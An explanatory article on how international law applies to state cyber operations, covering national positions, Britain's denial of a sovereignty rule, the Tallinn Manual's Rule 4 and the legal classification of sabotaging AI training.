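# National positions on international law in cyberspace and the sabotage of AI training

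## What law governs one state's hacking of another?

International law binds states in their dealings with each other, and governments agree that it covers what they do to each other through computers. A state's intelligence service or army might break into a network abroad to copy files, alter data or make machines stop working. No general treaty sets rules specifically for such operations, so lawyers apply older law: the United Nations Charter of 1945 and unwritten rules that grew out of what states do and regard as binding. Governments disagree about how this older law applies, especially to intrusions that injure nobody and break nothing.

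Many governments have published national positions, which are official statements of how they think international law applies to cyber operations. Much of the legal argument takes place in these statements, because states keep the operations secret and disputes about them rarely reach an international court.

### From spying to armed attack

The rules form a rough ladder. Australia described most of it in a short text published in the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), alongside texts from 14 other states. Australia's definitions are a good first guide, but other governments draw some of the lines differently.

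Espionage, the secret collection of information, is the least serious form of state hacking. An agency that breaks into a foreign ministry's mail server and copies the minister's letters, leaving the server running as before, is only spying. International law has traditionally not prohibited peacetime spying, although the target country usually treats it as a crime under its own law. The Tallinn Manual is a non-binding restatement of the law of cyber operations by independent experts. Its second edition, published in 2017, says that spying does not in itself violate international law but that the method might, according to *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited centre that hosted the experts. According to the same page, most of the experts also thought that an operation does not become lawful merely because it is espionage. An agency that wrecks the mail server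 while copying its contents is therefore still answerable for the damage.

States disagree about whether hacking that goes beyond espionage can break a rule of sovereignty. Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers on it. Under the claimed rule, a state breaks the law by violating that authority, even if it breaks no other rule. Suppose a foreign agency wipes the office computers of a private shipping firm, which then spends a month rebuilding its network. Nobody is hurt and the government is not coerced, yet a government that accepts the rule can call the act unlawful. The United Kingdom denies that the rule exists, and the governments that accept it differ over how much an intruder must do to break it. *Mapping the Position*, an article on these national statements, counts 27 states that had taken a position on sovereignty in cyberspace individually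 and the 55 members of the African Union, which had done so jointly.

States agree that the next rule, non-intervention, exists. It forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other may decide freely, such as its political system, economy or foreign policy. Australia considers means coercive if they deprive the victim state of control over such a matter, or if the attacker intends them to. Its examples include tampering with an electoral system to change the result of a vote and significantly disrupting a country's financial systems. Coercion is hard to define. A state that leaks a candidate's genuine emails may well sway an election, but voters and officials remain as free to decide as they were before. Governments disagree on whether the rule covers such leaks.

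More damaging operations may breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Its drafters had armies in mind, so Australia asks whether the scale and effects of a cyber activity are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as force. Malicious code that destroys a power station's turbines is a fairly clear case. The Australian test considers the direct and indirect consequences that the attacker intended or could reasonably expect, including damage to the functioning of critical infrastructure as well as physical destruction. Under that wording, an operation might amount to force without causing physical damage, provided the loss was serious or extensive.

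An armed attack is the most serious category and triggers the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Australia applies the term to a cyber activity that causes, or imminently threatens, damage equivalent to that of a traditional armed attack. An operation that opened the gates of a dam and flooded the town below would qualify. Under the usual interpretation, an armed attack is graver than other uses of force, so some states subjected to force have no right to use force in return.

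The ladder is a simplification, since its rules concern different things. Non-intervention protects a government's freedom to choose, while the two Charter thresholds concern the kind of harm that weapons cause. Altering a few lines in a vote-counting program can therefore be a grave intervention even if it causes no physical damage, while a fire in a private warehouse may be very destructive without coercing any government.

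How a victim state may respond depends on how international law classifies the hack. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful response, such as expelling diplomats, and needs no prior breach of the law. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, meant to make another state stop its own unlawful act. It can be a cyber operation, but it need not be. Australia gives the example of temporarily not performing certain treaty obligations owed to the offending state. A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, the most serious category.

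| What the operation amounts to | Retorsion | Countermeasures | Force in self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage and nothing more | Yes | No | No |
| A violation of sovereignty and nothing more | Yes | Only if the rule exists | No |
| A prohibited intervention | Yes | Yes | No |
| A use of force below an armed attack | Yes | Yes, but without force | No, on the usual reading |
| An armed attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

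The dispute over whether sovereignty is a rule has practical consequences in the second row. If the rule exists, the state whose shipping firm lost its network may take countermeasures, which are acts that the law would otherwise forbid. If it does not, that state has suffered no legal wrong and has no right to countermeasures. It also needs them less, because responding with the same kind of intrusion would break no rule either.

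Each of these breaches requires that a state was behind the operation. A state is legally responsible for its own agencies and for private hackers who work under its direction or control, but not for every criminal on its territory. Australia distinguishes three decisions that news reports tend to conflate: the factual finding of who carried out the operation, the legal finding that it broke international law, and the political choice to accuse someone. Australia also holds that a state that knows of unlawful activity coming from its territory, and is able to end it, should take reasonable steps to do so.

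### How unwritten rules form

The wording of the top two rungs comes from the UN Charter. The rule of sovereignty, if there is one, belongs to customary international law, unwritten law formed by the general practice of states that they accept as law. Practice alone is not enough. Governments have long greeted visiting heads of state with ceremony, but they do so out of courtesy, and leaving out the guard of honour breaks no law, whereas they refrain from arresting foreign ambassadors because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call this second element opinio juris, a state's belief that a practice is legally required or permitted.

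Cyber operations fit this scheme badly because they are mostly secret, and a government that denies having hacked anyone will not explain which rule it thought it was following. Spying, for example, is very common, but there is very little public argument that the law permits it.

National positions help to fill the gap. *A Compendium of Good Practices*, a 2024 guide from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes two ways they can count towards customary international law. A position can express a state's opinion about its rights and duties, or it can itself be evidence of state practice. It may also bear on the meaning of a treaty, by setting out how a government interprets the UN Charter when applying it to cyber operations.

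Lawyers can argue from custom in more than one way, however. One is to look for a new rule that states have developed specifically for cyber operations, for which the recent statements are nearly the only evidence. Another is to argue that an old general rule covers computers as it covers everything else on a state's territory. *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities* considers this second approach, including whether practice from before the computer age is still relevant. The choice affects who has to prove what. Someone who thinks sovereignty was always a binding rule will ask why computers should be exempt, while someone who doubts this will ask for cases in which states treated a mere intrusion as unlawful.

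The legal weight of a national position is uncertain. Kubo Macak of the University of Exeter, who discussed the subject with representatives of almost 50 nations, argues that these positions differ from purely political declarations because they contain legal reasoning. Maddern (2026) reports in *New study reveals how national cyber positions can shape the future* that Macak wants governments to state expressly what legal significance they intend their positions to have. Macak also sees a possible role for the UN's International Law Commission, or for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. An express statement can qualify a published position, but a government that has stayed silent has no equivalent way to tell others how to interpret its silence.

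### Who has published a position

By October 2026, 37 states had issued national positions, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). That is fewer than one in five of the UN's 193 members. A speaker who co-wrote a handbook on drafting such positions told the Council of Europe that the first appeared in 2012 and that their number clearly rose in 2018 and 2019. UNIDIR counted 29 in 2024, more than half of them from the UN's Western European and Others Group. The African Union and the European Union have also published positions as groups, so more governments have taken part in some form than the count of individual states shows.

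A national position is usually a formal statement from a foreign ministry, but no rule prescribes its form or contents. British Attorneys General have set out their government's views in speeches, and the French armed forces ministry published France's position. Length also varies. In the UN General Assembly compendium, Australia's submission takes up about fourteen pages, including case studies, and Kazakhstan's about one. A typical paper goes through the rules in turn and gives the government's interpretation of each. Slovenia's paper, for instance, starts from the premise that cyberspace is only a means of affecting people and objects on land, at sea, in the air and in space, not a new legal domain. It concludes that the existing rules for those domains apply, and then turns to sovereignty.

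Governments also have policy reasons for publishing their positions. In January 2024, UNIDIR brought together officials from 19 of the states that had already done so. The officials cited transparency and avoiding misunderstandings that might escalate, and some suggested that a published red line could deter an attacker. A position written partly to deter is still evidence of what a government believes the law to be, but the government probably considered its effect when drafting it.

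### The record at the United Nations

The common ground comes mostly from a series of UN negotiations. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) traces their history. In 2013 a Group of Governmental Experts, a panel with members from a limited number of states, recognised for the first time that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information technology. Its successor in 2015 listed central principles, including sovereign equality, non-intervention and the ban on force, and drew up 11 voluntary, non-binding norms. The next group failed to reach consensus in 2017, in part because its members could not agree on how the law applies. Two bodies then worked in parallel and both reported in 2021. One was another expert group, whose report went into more legal detail. The other was a working group open to every UN member, whose shorter report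 had the authority of a consensus among all of them. A second open working group began in 2021 and concluded in July 2025 (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026, *Unpacking the UN OEWG on ICT in the Context of International Security*). Its successor is the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a permanent forum. The Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July.

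During the 2021–2025 talks, delegations disagreed over whether existing law is enough. Australia, Japan, the European Union and others wanted to work out how it applies. Russia, Iran, Cuba and China were among those that saw gaps and favoured new binding rules, and Russia circulated a concept for a UN convention. Brazil and the Philippines considered the two approaches compatible. The group's second progress report, in 2023, noted only that states might develop additional binding obligations in future, if appropriate. Consensus texts like this establish that sovereignty and non-intervention matter in cyberspace, but they leave open whether wiping a foreign firm's computers is unlawful. Any answer to that has to come from the national positions.

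### Peacetime, and the case of AI training

The ladder describes the law between states that are at peace. International humanitarian law also applies once an armed conflict is under way, and only then, as the 2021 expert group noted. It has its own tests, such as whether a target is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* describes drone strikes that hit Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026, during the Gulf war. The lawfulness of such a strike depends largely on those wartime tests, which do not apply to a quiet intrusion into a data centre in a country at peace.

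Some delegations raised the strategic risks of disrupting data centres at the July 2026 plenary of the peacetime talks, according to the meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Many data centres hold the chips on which companies train AI models. Training is a long computation in which a model learns from data, and it produces a set of stored numbers called weights. Training depends on the data centre's power and cooling as much as on the chips and the data.

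Writers on security policy have discussed sabotaging a rival country's AI training as state policy. Some versions would destroy equipment or endanger people and come near the Charter thresholds, but most would fall below them. Copying a model's weights is spying. If an agency corrupts the training data or makes a run fail, the owner may lose months of work and a great deal of money, even though no chips are damaged and nobody is hurt. Unless the victim's government can show coercion, its claim that the act was unlawful may rest entirely on the disputed rule of sovereignty.

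## What did the United Kingdom say about sovereignty in 2018, and what does it say now?

The United Kingdom holds that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, not itself a rule that prohibits cyber operations. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, announced this position on 23 May 2018 at Chatham House, a policy institute in London. He was the first minister to put on record how Britain applies international law to cyberspace. According to a commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, no state had previously taken an official view on whether sovereignty is a rule.

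Wright's *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (2018) covers sovereignty in fewer than 100 words. The passage follows a discussion of more serious operations and is hard to understand without it.

### Reactors, elections and countermeasures

Wright judged the gravest cyber operations by their results. He said that a state that interferes with a British nuclear reactor and causes widespread loss of life has used force unlawfully or committed an armed attack, even if it acts through a computer. Disabling air traffic control systems so that airliners crash is as unlawful as bombing the control tower. The right of self-defence arises when a cyber operation causes, or imminently threatens, death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack. Both of his examples involve many deaths, so an operation that only cost a company money seems to fall well short of them.

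For operations below the level of force, Wright relied on the rule of non-intervention. He took it from the International Court of Justice's 1986 decision in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, partly over American support for armed rebels. The Court treated coercion as the essence of a prohibited intervention. Wright said it "must surely be a breach" of the rule to manipulate an electoral system to alter the result, interfere with the fundamental operation of Parliament, or attack the stability of the financial system. He thought that operations against essential medical services could also be prohibited interventions, or even armed attacks. He admitted that states were still debating the rule's boundaries.

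A state that suffers a prohibited intervention may respond with countermeasures. Wright accepted most of the usual conditions. The victim must be confident about who was responsible, act only against that state, not use force, and do no more than is necessary and proportionate to make the other state stop. He departed from the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, on one point, prior notice. He said Britain is not always obliged to warn a hostile state before taking countermeasures against a covert cyber intrusion, because a warning could expose "highly sensitive capabilities". As Just Security pointed out, this reason was practical rather than legal, although the Tallinn Manual had also treated notice as unnecessary where it would make the countermeasure meaningless.

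### What Wright denied

Wright then turned to operations too slight to count as intervention. He said some people argued for a "cyber specific rule" under which a state violates another state's territorial sovereignty by interfering in that state's computer networks without its consent. He was "not persuaded that we can currently extrapolate" such a rule from the general principle of sovereignty. The government's position was therefore that "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law".

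Wright's denial is fairly narrow. He rejected the claim that interfering in a foreign network is unlawful merely because the other state did not agree to it. He still treated sovereignty as legally important, calling it fundamental and describing non-intervention as protecting the matters at its heart. He also considered some acts short of force unlawful, including his election and banking examples. His words "currently" and "current" leave room for a rule to develop later.

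Wright's denial was also limited to cyber operations. He did not claim that a state may fly military aircraft through foreign airspace or send its police to make arrests abroad. Douglas Wilson, Director General of the Attorney General's Office, made the point more fully in a 2022 discussion that Chatham House transcribed. He listed overflight, passage by sea and the enforcement of one state's laws on another's territory as matters on which sovereignty has produced specific obligations. He said government lawyers had looked through such obligations and found none that forbids espionage, or certain other cyber effects below the level of a prohibited intervention.

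Wright's denial also affects countries that have no part in a dispute. Attackers usually work through hijacked computers in several countries, as Just Security explained, and a state that wants to stop them can hardly avoid affecting some of those machines. A strict rule of sovereignty would require the consent of every host country. Under Wright's view, the state should consider those countries' interests but does not always need their consent, provided its action is not a prohibited intervention. The commentary welcomed this result, but one of its authors had co-written an article before Wright's speech arguing that there was too little evidence for a rule of sovereignty.

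### The 2021 submission

The UK government put its position in writing for the UN expert group that reported in 2021. *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) reaches the same conclusion as the speech by a different argument. The paper does not repeat Wright's flat statement that no such rule exists. Instead, the government argues that any prohibition on state conduct, in cyberspace or elsewhere, must be "clearly established" in customary international law or in a treaty that binds the states concerned. It adds that the general concept of sovereignty is not by itself a "sufficient or clear basis" for prohibiting cyber conduct beyond what the rule on non-intervention already prohibits.

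The test puts the burden of proof on whoever says that an operation is unlawful, so a government that accuses another of violating its sovereignty has to show that states treat such intrusions as forbidden. The submission makes much the same point near its beginning, where it says that states have the right to exercise their cyber capabilities, subject to any restrictions that international law imposes.

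The government reasoned the same way about due diligence, the claimed duty of a state to stop others from using its territory for harmful operations. States had agreed at the UN that they should not knowingly allow such use, but they had expressly called this a non-binding norm, so the government concluded that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a customary rule specific to cyberspace. Britain therefore asks less of a state that knowingly tolerates hackers on its territory than Australia, which expects such a state to take reasonable steps to stop them.

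The submission was more cautious than Wright about non-intervention. It said that operations against elections, the financial system or essential medical services "could all, depending on the circumstances" break the rule, whereas Wright had been nearly certain about the first two. The submission also suggested that a wider pattern of cyber operations, which may begin and end almost instantly, might together amount to an unlawful act that justifies a response. This helps victims, since a state that suffers many small intrusions could then have a claim that no single intrusion would support, but the government did not explain how to add the intrusions up.

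It also wrote that differing views about sovereignty should not stop states from agreeing that a particular act was unlawful. The next Attorney General to speak on the subject based a speech on that idea.

### Coercion as loss of control

Suella Braverman spoke at Chatham House in May 2022, four years after Wright. Her speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*, repeats the sovereignty position of the 2021 submission almost word for word, but adds a new account of coercion.

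Some lawyers think that a state coerces another only if it compels a specific act or omission. Braverman gave two examples that would meet this test: a cyber operation that delays an election and one that stops a government from distributing tax revenue to pay for essential services. She argued that coercion can be broader. She considered an intervention unlawful if it is "forcible, dictatorial, or otherwise coercive" and deprives a state of its "freedom of control" over matters that it is entitled to decide freely. In her view, governments should be ready to consider disruptive operations coercive even if nobody can identify a specific course of conduct that the victim was forced into or prevented from taking.

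The difference is easiest to see when the attacker makes no demand, for example if a foreign agency shuts down a country's hospital computers. On the narrower reading, it is difficult to say what the government has been compelled to do. On Braverman's reading, the government has lost control over the provision of medical care, and that may be enough to count as coercion. Australia's text in the UN General Assembly compendium had already defined coercion by loss of control.

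Braverman illustrated the rule with four sectors.

| Sector | What the rule protects | Operations that could be unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Secure and reliable supply to the population | Cutting power to housing, healthcare, education, civil administration or banking; stopping the national supply chain by damaging or blocking access to pipelines, interchanges and depots; preventing power generation |
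| Medical care | Essential medical services | Disrupting the systems that control emergency medical transport, such as telephone dispatch; making hospital computers stop working; disrupting supply chains for essential medicines and vaccines |
| Economic stability | The state's freedom to manage its economy and ensure crucial financial services | Disrupting the networks on which monetary policy, taxation or public spending depends; disrupting the systems behind lending, saving and insurance across the economy |
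| Democratic processes | Free and fair elections | Disrupting the systems that control vote counts in order to change the outcome; preventing an election altogether, for example by making voter registration fail |

In her account, these operations are unlawful only if the interference is coercive, and each case depends on its facts, including the operation's overall scale and effect. The list is also incomplete. Shehzad Charania, then director of legal affairs at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, told the Chatham House audience that the government had chosen the four sectors because a breach there would be so grave, not because they were technically weak. Data centres are not on the list, although several of the listed services may well run on them.

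### How the parts fit together

Taken alone, the no-rule view sets a high threshold for illegality. An operation that falls below the use of force and coerces nobody is generally lawful, whether the state only explores a network or does costly damage to it. The broad reading of coercion lowers the threshold for serious disruption, so a state that blacks out a city can break international law even if it causes no explosion and issues no ultimatum.

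A government that recognises few breaches of international law can take countermeasures less often when it is the victim, and must rely more on retorsion. Braverman mentioned sanctions, travel restrictions and exclusion from international groupings as forms of retorsion. She said that more detail on what is unlawful would make it clearer when "robust measures" are justified.

NotPetya, destructive software that Britain and its allies attributed to the Russian military, spread around the world in 2017. Braverman said it disrupted Ukraine's financial, energy and government institutions and cost firms in shipping, food production, pharmaceutical research and advertising hundreds of millions in recovery. She did not say which rule, if any, it had broken. By her criteria, Ukraine would have a reasonable claim of intervention, since the attack hit two of her four sectors as well as the government.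 The home country of an affected advertising company would have a much weaker claim, even though the same code did the damage, because it is hard to see what that government had lost the freedom to decide.

Copying data is a simpler case. Someone at the 2022 event asked whether a state breaks international law if its intelligence agencies take terabytes of classified documents from another government's computer without harming the machine. According to the Chatham House transcript, Charania answered that Britain does not think so, and the amount taken made no difference to the answer.

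In many of the serious cases, a government that accepts a rule of sovereignty and one that denies it would probably both call the operation unlawful. Harriet Moynihan, a lawyer, reached this conclusion after working through a set of scenarios before Braverman spoke. In *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019), a paper for Chatham House, she found that breaches of non-intervention and violations of sovereignty often overlap in practice, so the two camps are closer than they look. Wilson credited the paper with identifying this and said the government had decided to talk more about "destinations" than about the legal routes to them.

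### Sovereignty under another name?

One objection to the broad reading of coercion is that it brings back the sovereignty rule Britain rejected. If disruption can be coercive without any demand, and without forcing the victim to do anything in particular, the non-intervention rule starts to cover operations that other governments treat as violations of sovereignty.

Mark Visger, who teaches at the US Military Academy, described part of this criticism in *The International Law Sovereignty Debate and Development of International Norms* (2022). Visger reported that some scholars think Braverman misread coercion, which they take to depend on an intention to coerce. Visger also warned that such a broad interpretation might turn almost every cyberattack into a coercive intervention. But Visger was fairly sympathetic and defended the British examples, arguing that a state that has chosen to provide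 its citizens with electricity has made a decision about its economic and social system. An attacker who cuts off the power takes that choice away, and in this sense coerces the state into not providing electricity.

The defence works well for electricity, but it also applies to too much else. Governments have also chosen to run licensing databases and museum websites, and anyone who takes these offline frustrates that choice in the same way. The requirement to consider scale and effects, together with the seriousness of the examples in the speech, excludes such trivial cases. These limits are sensible but leave a lot to judgement.

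The British reply starts from the 2021 test. Nobody disputes that non-intervention is a rule. The International Court of Justice has applied it, and Braverman cited British statements from 1966 and 1970 that tied it to the sovereign equality of states. But even the governments that believe in a rule of sovereignty for cyberspace do not agree on what it forbids. Wilson noted that the French and Canadian statements differ widely on this. States that want the prohibition can create it by treaty or let it develop through custom, and Wilson said the British position was worded to show openness to both. Until they do, the law may have gaps, which Wilson, speaking personally, called "a feature of the system".

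This answer supports the existence of the two rules better than it supports their breadth. Braverman herself said that the precise boundaries of coercion had yet to crystallise. If only clearly established law counts, the narrower meaning of coercion, which everyone accepts, would seem preferable to the one she proposed. Britain could reply that it is only applying an old rule to new facts, but supporters of a sovereignty rule say the same about theirs, and it is not obvious why the argument should succeed for one rule and fail for the other.

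The charge that the British version quietly brings sovereignty back is only partly right, because that version still requires an effect on something the state is entitled to decide, and a loss of control over it. Those requirements exclude the copied documents and, most likely, a private firm's wiped computers, which are among the cases where a rule of sovereignty would matter most.

The omission has already made it harder for Britain to support its accusation that Russia broke international law through operations that included entering government and private networks and copying data. *Un-caging the bear* (Biller and Schmitt, 2018) examined the new position within months of Wright's speech. According to Visger, it argued that such operations would probably not be unlawful without a rule of sovereignty. Charania comes close to conceding this in the answer about the classified documents, at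 least where the intruder only copies data.

Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the international lawyer who chaired the 2022 event, said Britain was in a fairly small minority on sovereignty. The government had suggested that states can agree an act is unlawful without agreeing on the reason. She compared this to police officers announcing a prosecution without being able to name the offence. Wilson replied that countries often disagree on even the most basic rules yet reach the same result in a given case. That is true when a cyber operation disables a hospital. In other cases the result depends on which rule applies, because a victim that must prove coercion may fail where one that need only prove damage would succeed.

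### Statements in 2025 and 2026

Britain has neither withdrawn nor repeated the position in its recent statements at the UN. In the UK government's *Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures* (2025), delivered to a General Assembly committee that October, the delegation called on all states to uphold existing international law. It named the UN Charter, state responsibility, human rights law and humanitarian law, but did not mention sovereignty or non-intervention.

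In July 2026, at the first substantive session of the Global Mechanism, the British delegation repeated that states have a right to exercise cyber capabilities within the limits of international law, according to the transcript of the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). It also referred to Britain's detailed public statements on prohibited interventions, countermeasures, the use of force and cyber operations in armed conflict, a list that did not include sovereignty. The EU, by contrast, put state sovereignty first among the "fundamental principles and rules" that apply in cyberspace. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states that did not include the United Kingdom, proposed sovereignty and non-intervention as the first area of law for the new body to discuss.

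Britain's silence could reflect tact, or a wish not to reopen an argument in which it has few allies. The silence is not good evidence that Britain changed its position, since its delegation was still referring other governments to what Britain had already published. The 2021 wording, which Braverman restated in 2022, therefore appears to remain the current position on sovereignty.

Her account of coercion has not settled the matter either. New Zealand told the same July meeting that states agree coercive cyber operations are unlawful, but that the threshold at which an operation becomes coercive is "less settled". That threshold matters more to Britain than to most governments, because Britain recognises no lesser breach that would cover an intrusion below it.

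## Is violating sovereignty unlawful in itself?

Most international lawyers who work on cyber operations think that violating sovereignty is unlawful in itself, as Lahmann wrote in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* (2021). They usually start from the Tallinn Manual. Rule 4 of its 2017 edition reads: "A State must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State." In 2018, Britain denied that any such rule exists.

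### The manual and its authority

Nineteen experts wrote the 2017 edition. Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the University of Exeter and the US Naval War College, directed the project, and Liis Vihul was its managing editor. The first edition, from 2013, dealt with cyber warfare, while the second covers cyber operations more generally.

The manual has the authority of legal scholarship. The statute of the International Court of Justice allows the Court to use the writings of leading scholars as a subsidiary means of determining what the law is. *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017) claims that status for both editions, which together drew on nearly forty scholars. Such writings can help show that a customary rule exists, but they cannot create one.

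Before the manual was published, the Dutch foreign ministry held three meetings in 2015 and 2016 at which more than fifty states and international organisations discussed a draft of Rule 4. Many states later sent written comments. According to Schmitt and Vihul, none of them objected meaningfully to the rule. This is weak evidence of what governments believed, because the comments were unofficial, Schmitt and Vihul had run the project, and Britain publicly rejected the rule little more than a year after the manual appeared. In 2021 the NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn launched a five-year project to prepare a third edition, which is meant to take account of what states have said and done since the second.

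### What Rule 4 prohibits

Rule 4 does not define a violation, but the commentary gives two grounds. A state can infringe another's territorial integrity, or it can interfere with or usurp the other's inherently governmental functions, which only a government may perform or authorise. The table shows what the experts concluded. The Sony example comes from Schmitt and Vihul's shorter essay, *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, and the Hague example comes from Wheatley's *Election Hacking, the Rule of Sovereignty, and Deductive Reasoning*.

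| Operation | The experts' conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hack a computer while physically in the other state | Violation (for pure spying, only a majority thought so) | Russian military intelligence officers targeted the Wi-Fi of the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague in 2018 |
| A remote operation injures people or damages property | Violation | Code makes an industrial machine break itself |
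| A remote operation disables equipment, and the owner has to repair or replace it | Violation | Hackers ruined about three-quarters of the computers and servers at Sony Pictures' main operations in 2014 (a violation only if a state was responsible) |
| A remote operation has lesser effects | No agreement | A firm loses its data but restores it from backups on the same machines |
| A remote operation interferes with a governmental function | Violation, even without damage | Hackers stop a tax authority from collecting taxes |
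| A remote operation usurps a governmental function | Violation, even without damage | Police search a computer abroad without the other state's consent |

Violations of sovereignty had usually involved physical acts on foreign soil, so the experts reasoned by analogy that a remote operation with physical consequences there should also count as a violation. They treated operations that permanently disable equipment the same way. As Schmitt and Vihul point out, a server park is equally useless whether someone blows it up or permanently disables its systems.

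The experts disagreed about operations with lesser effects. Some would have counted only those that cause damage or loss of functionality as violations. Others thought that further operations could violate sovereignty, since a state is entitled to control access to its territory, but they could not agree on which ones. This leaves many cases unresolved. Under the manual, the foreign agency that wiped the shipping firm's computers violated sovereignty if the firm had to buy new drives, but the experts did not agree on whether it did if the firm only had to reinstall its software. Hacking that ruins an AI training run without harming the servers would probably be unresolved too.

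Governmental functions have more protection, because interfering with them can violate sovereignty without damage or coercion. The experts took this idea from the 1928 Island of Palmas arbitration, in which Max Huber defined sovereignty as the right to exercise the functions of a state in a territory to the exclusion of any other state. They found it hard to say exactly which functions qualify, but were confident that elections, social services, diplomacy and key defence activities do.

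### The case for a rule

Schmitt and Vihul begin with the law before computers. They hold that states have long had a general duty to respect one another's territory, and that a state can breach this duty without using force or coercion. Their main evidence is a series of court judgments.

The best known case is Corfu Channel. British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and the Royal Navy later swept the strait without Albania's consent. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that the warships had been entitled to pass through, but that the minesweeping violated Albanian sovereignty. Britain had claimed a right to be in the strait and did not argue that a state may lawfully violate another's sovereignty.

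In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the Court found that the United States had violated Nicaragua's sovereignty as well as the rules on force and intervention. Laying mines in Nicaraguan ports broke more than one rule, but the Court relied on sovereignty alone in finding unarmed American flights over the country unlawful, as Spector stresses in *In Defense of Sovereignty, in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0*. In 2015 the Court ruled that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels and stationing troops on Costa Rican land. It saw no need to decide whether this was also a use of force.

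States have made similar complaints outside court. Argentina protested in 1960 when Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory, and the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation. Canada alleged a violation of sovereignty after a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over its territory in 1978. Schmitt and Vihul also compare how the United States responded when the Soviet Union shot down two of its spy planes in 1960. It condemned the attack on an RB-47, which it said was over the high seas, but did not protest about a U-2 that had been in Soviet airspace. They infer that the US government knew the U-2 had no right to be there.

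The last part of the argument is that servers and cables stand on some state's territory, so the old duty covers them unless states agree on an exception, as they did for outer space. Anyone who wants an exemption would then bear the burden of proof.

### The case against

Gary Corn was the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command and Robert Taylor was a former senior lawyer at the Defense Department when they wrote *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* in a personal capacity in 2017. They accept that international law prohibits force and coercive intervention by computer, but they see too little state practice or opinio juris to support any further prohibition based on sovereignty.

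Corn and Taylor point out that sovereignty has very different consequences in different domains. Satellites may pass above any country. Aircraft need permission to enter foreign airspace, except in emergencies and a few other cases. Ships may sail through another state's territorial waters without permission, under certain conditions. Corn and Taylor conclude that states have worked out a regime for each domain to suit their practical needs, but have not yet done so for cyberspace. They also cite the long practice of espionage in support of their view.

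They also worry about having to ask every host country for consent. A state fighting the Islamic State group, which was then using servers around the world, might lose time and secrecy by asking, even if its operation would have no noticeable effect in the host country.

Schmitt and Vihul reply that Rule 4 would not necessarily prevent such operations, because a state can reasonably argue that it may break into a terrorist group's accounts abroad if it causes neither physical damage nor a loss of functionality. The two sides are therefore closer on counter-terrorism than their language suggests, but they are much further apart on commercial sabotage. Schmitt and Vihul point out that, on Corn and Taylor's view, it would usually be lawful for a state to disrupt another country's commercial computer systems to give its own companies an advantage, because the operation would coerce nobody and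 would not concern a matter reserved to the government.

### Do the judgments depend on physical presence?

Corn and Taylor respond to the court rulings in a footnote. They write that the facts in these cases involved a substantial military presence, control of territory or, in some instances, violence, so the rulings offer little guidance on slighter intrusions. That description fits Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of their examples, but not the unarmed flights over Nicaragua. In the Corfu Channel case, the warships were a military presence, but the Court condemned the minesweeping only as a violation of sovereignty, not as force or intervention. The judgments do not seem to require any particular degree of harm.

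In all of these cases, however, the offending state had ships, aircraft or people on the other's territory, whereas a hacker working from home does not. There is very little authority on harm caused from outside, and Wheatley points to a part of the 2015 judgment that counts against the manual. Nicaragua had complained that sediment from Costa Rican road works was building up on its side of the border, and called this a physical invasion. The Court was not convinced, as it found no evidence that Costa Rica had exercised authority in Nicaragua or carried out any activity there.

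Sediment is an imperfect comparison because it was a by-product of building a road. An intelligence agency that plants code on a foreign server intends the code to run there, which might count as carrying out an activity on foreign soil. Radioactive fallout would have been another useful test. Australia argued in the 1970s that fallout from French nuclear tests violated its sovereignty, but the Court dismissed the case without ruling on the point. Canada settled its satellite claim, which also relied on a treaty about damage from space objects.

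Wheatley concludes that Britain is wrong to deny that a rule of sovereignty exists, but that the rule is narrower than the manual claims. It prohibits agents from hacking while on foreign territory, and it prohibits remote operations that usurp a governmental function, such as a police search. It does not prohibit other remote operations, even destructive ones. If Wheatley is right, sabotage carried out from abroad mostly does not violate the rule, which is the result Britain reaches by denying that the rule exists.

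Wheatley argues, in part, that a right to control entry cannot explain why the manual requires damage. If a foreign state does wrong by crossing the border without consent, it does wrong whether or not it breaks anything. The consistent position would be that every intrusion is unlawful, but most states and most lawyers reject that.

This is a weakness in the manual's account, though perhaps not a fatal one. Legal rules often have thresholds that nobody could deduce from their purpose. Spector, one of the manual's experts, suggests looking at cross-border pollution, where lawyers connect respect for territory with appreciable damage. A similar threshold for malicious code would not be strange, but states would have to adopt it.

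Wheatley also rejects the manual's ban on interfering with governmental functions. Non-intervention already covers interference in a state's affairs, but only if it is coercive, and Wheatley argues that a second rule without the coercion requirement would replace the first. This seems too strong. The Court said in the Nicaragua case that the rules on sovereignty, force and intervention inevitably overlap, and non-intervention would still cover much that a ban limited to a few core functions would not. The coercion requirement would lose most of its importance for elections, however, and the manual's supporters need to explain better why states would have kept it.

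### How much have states protested?

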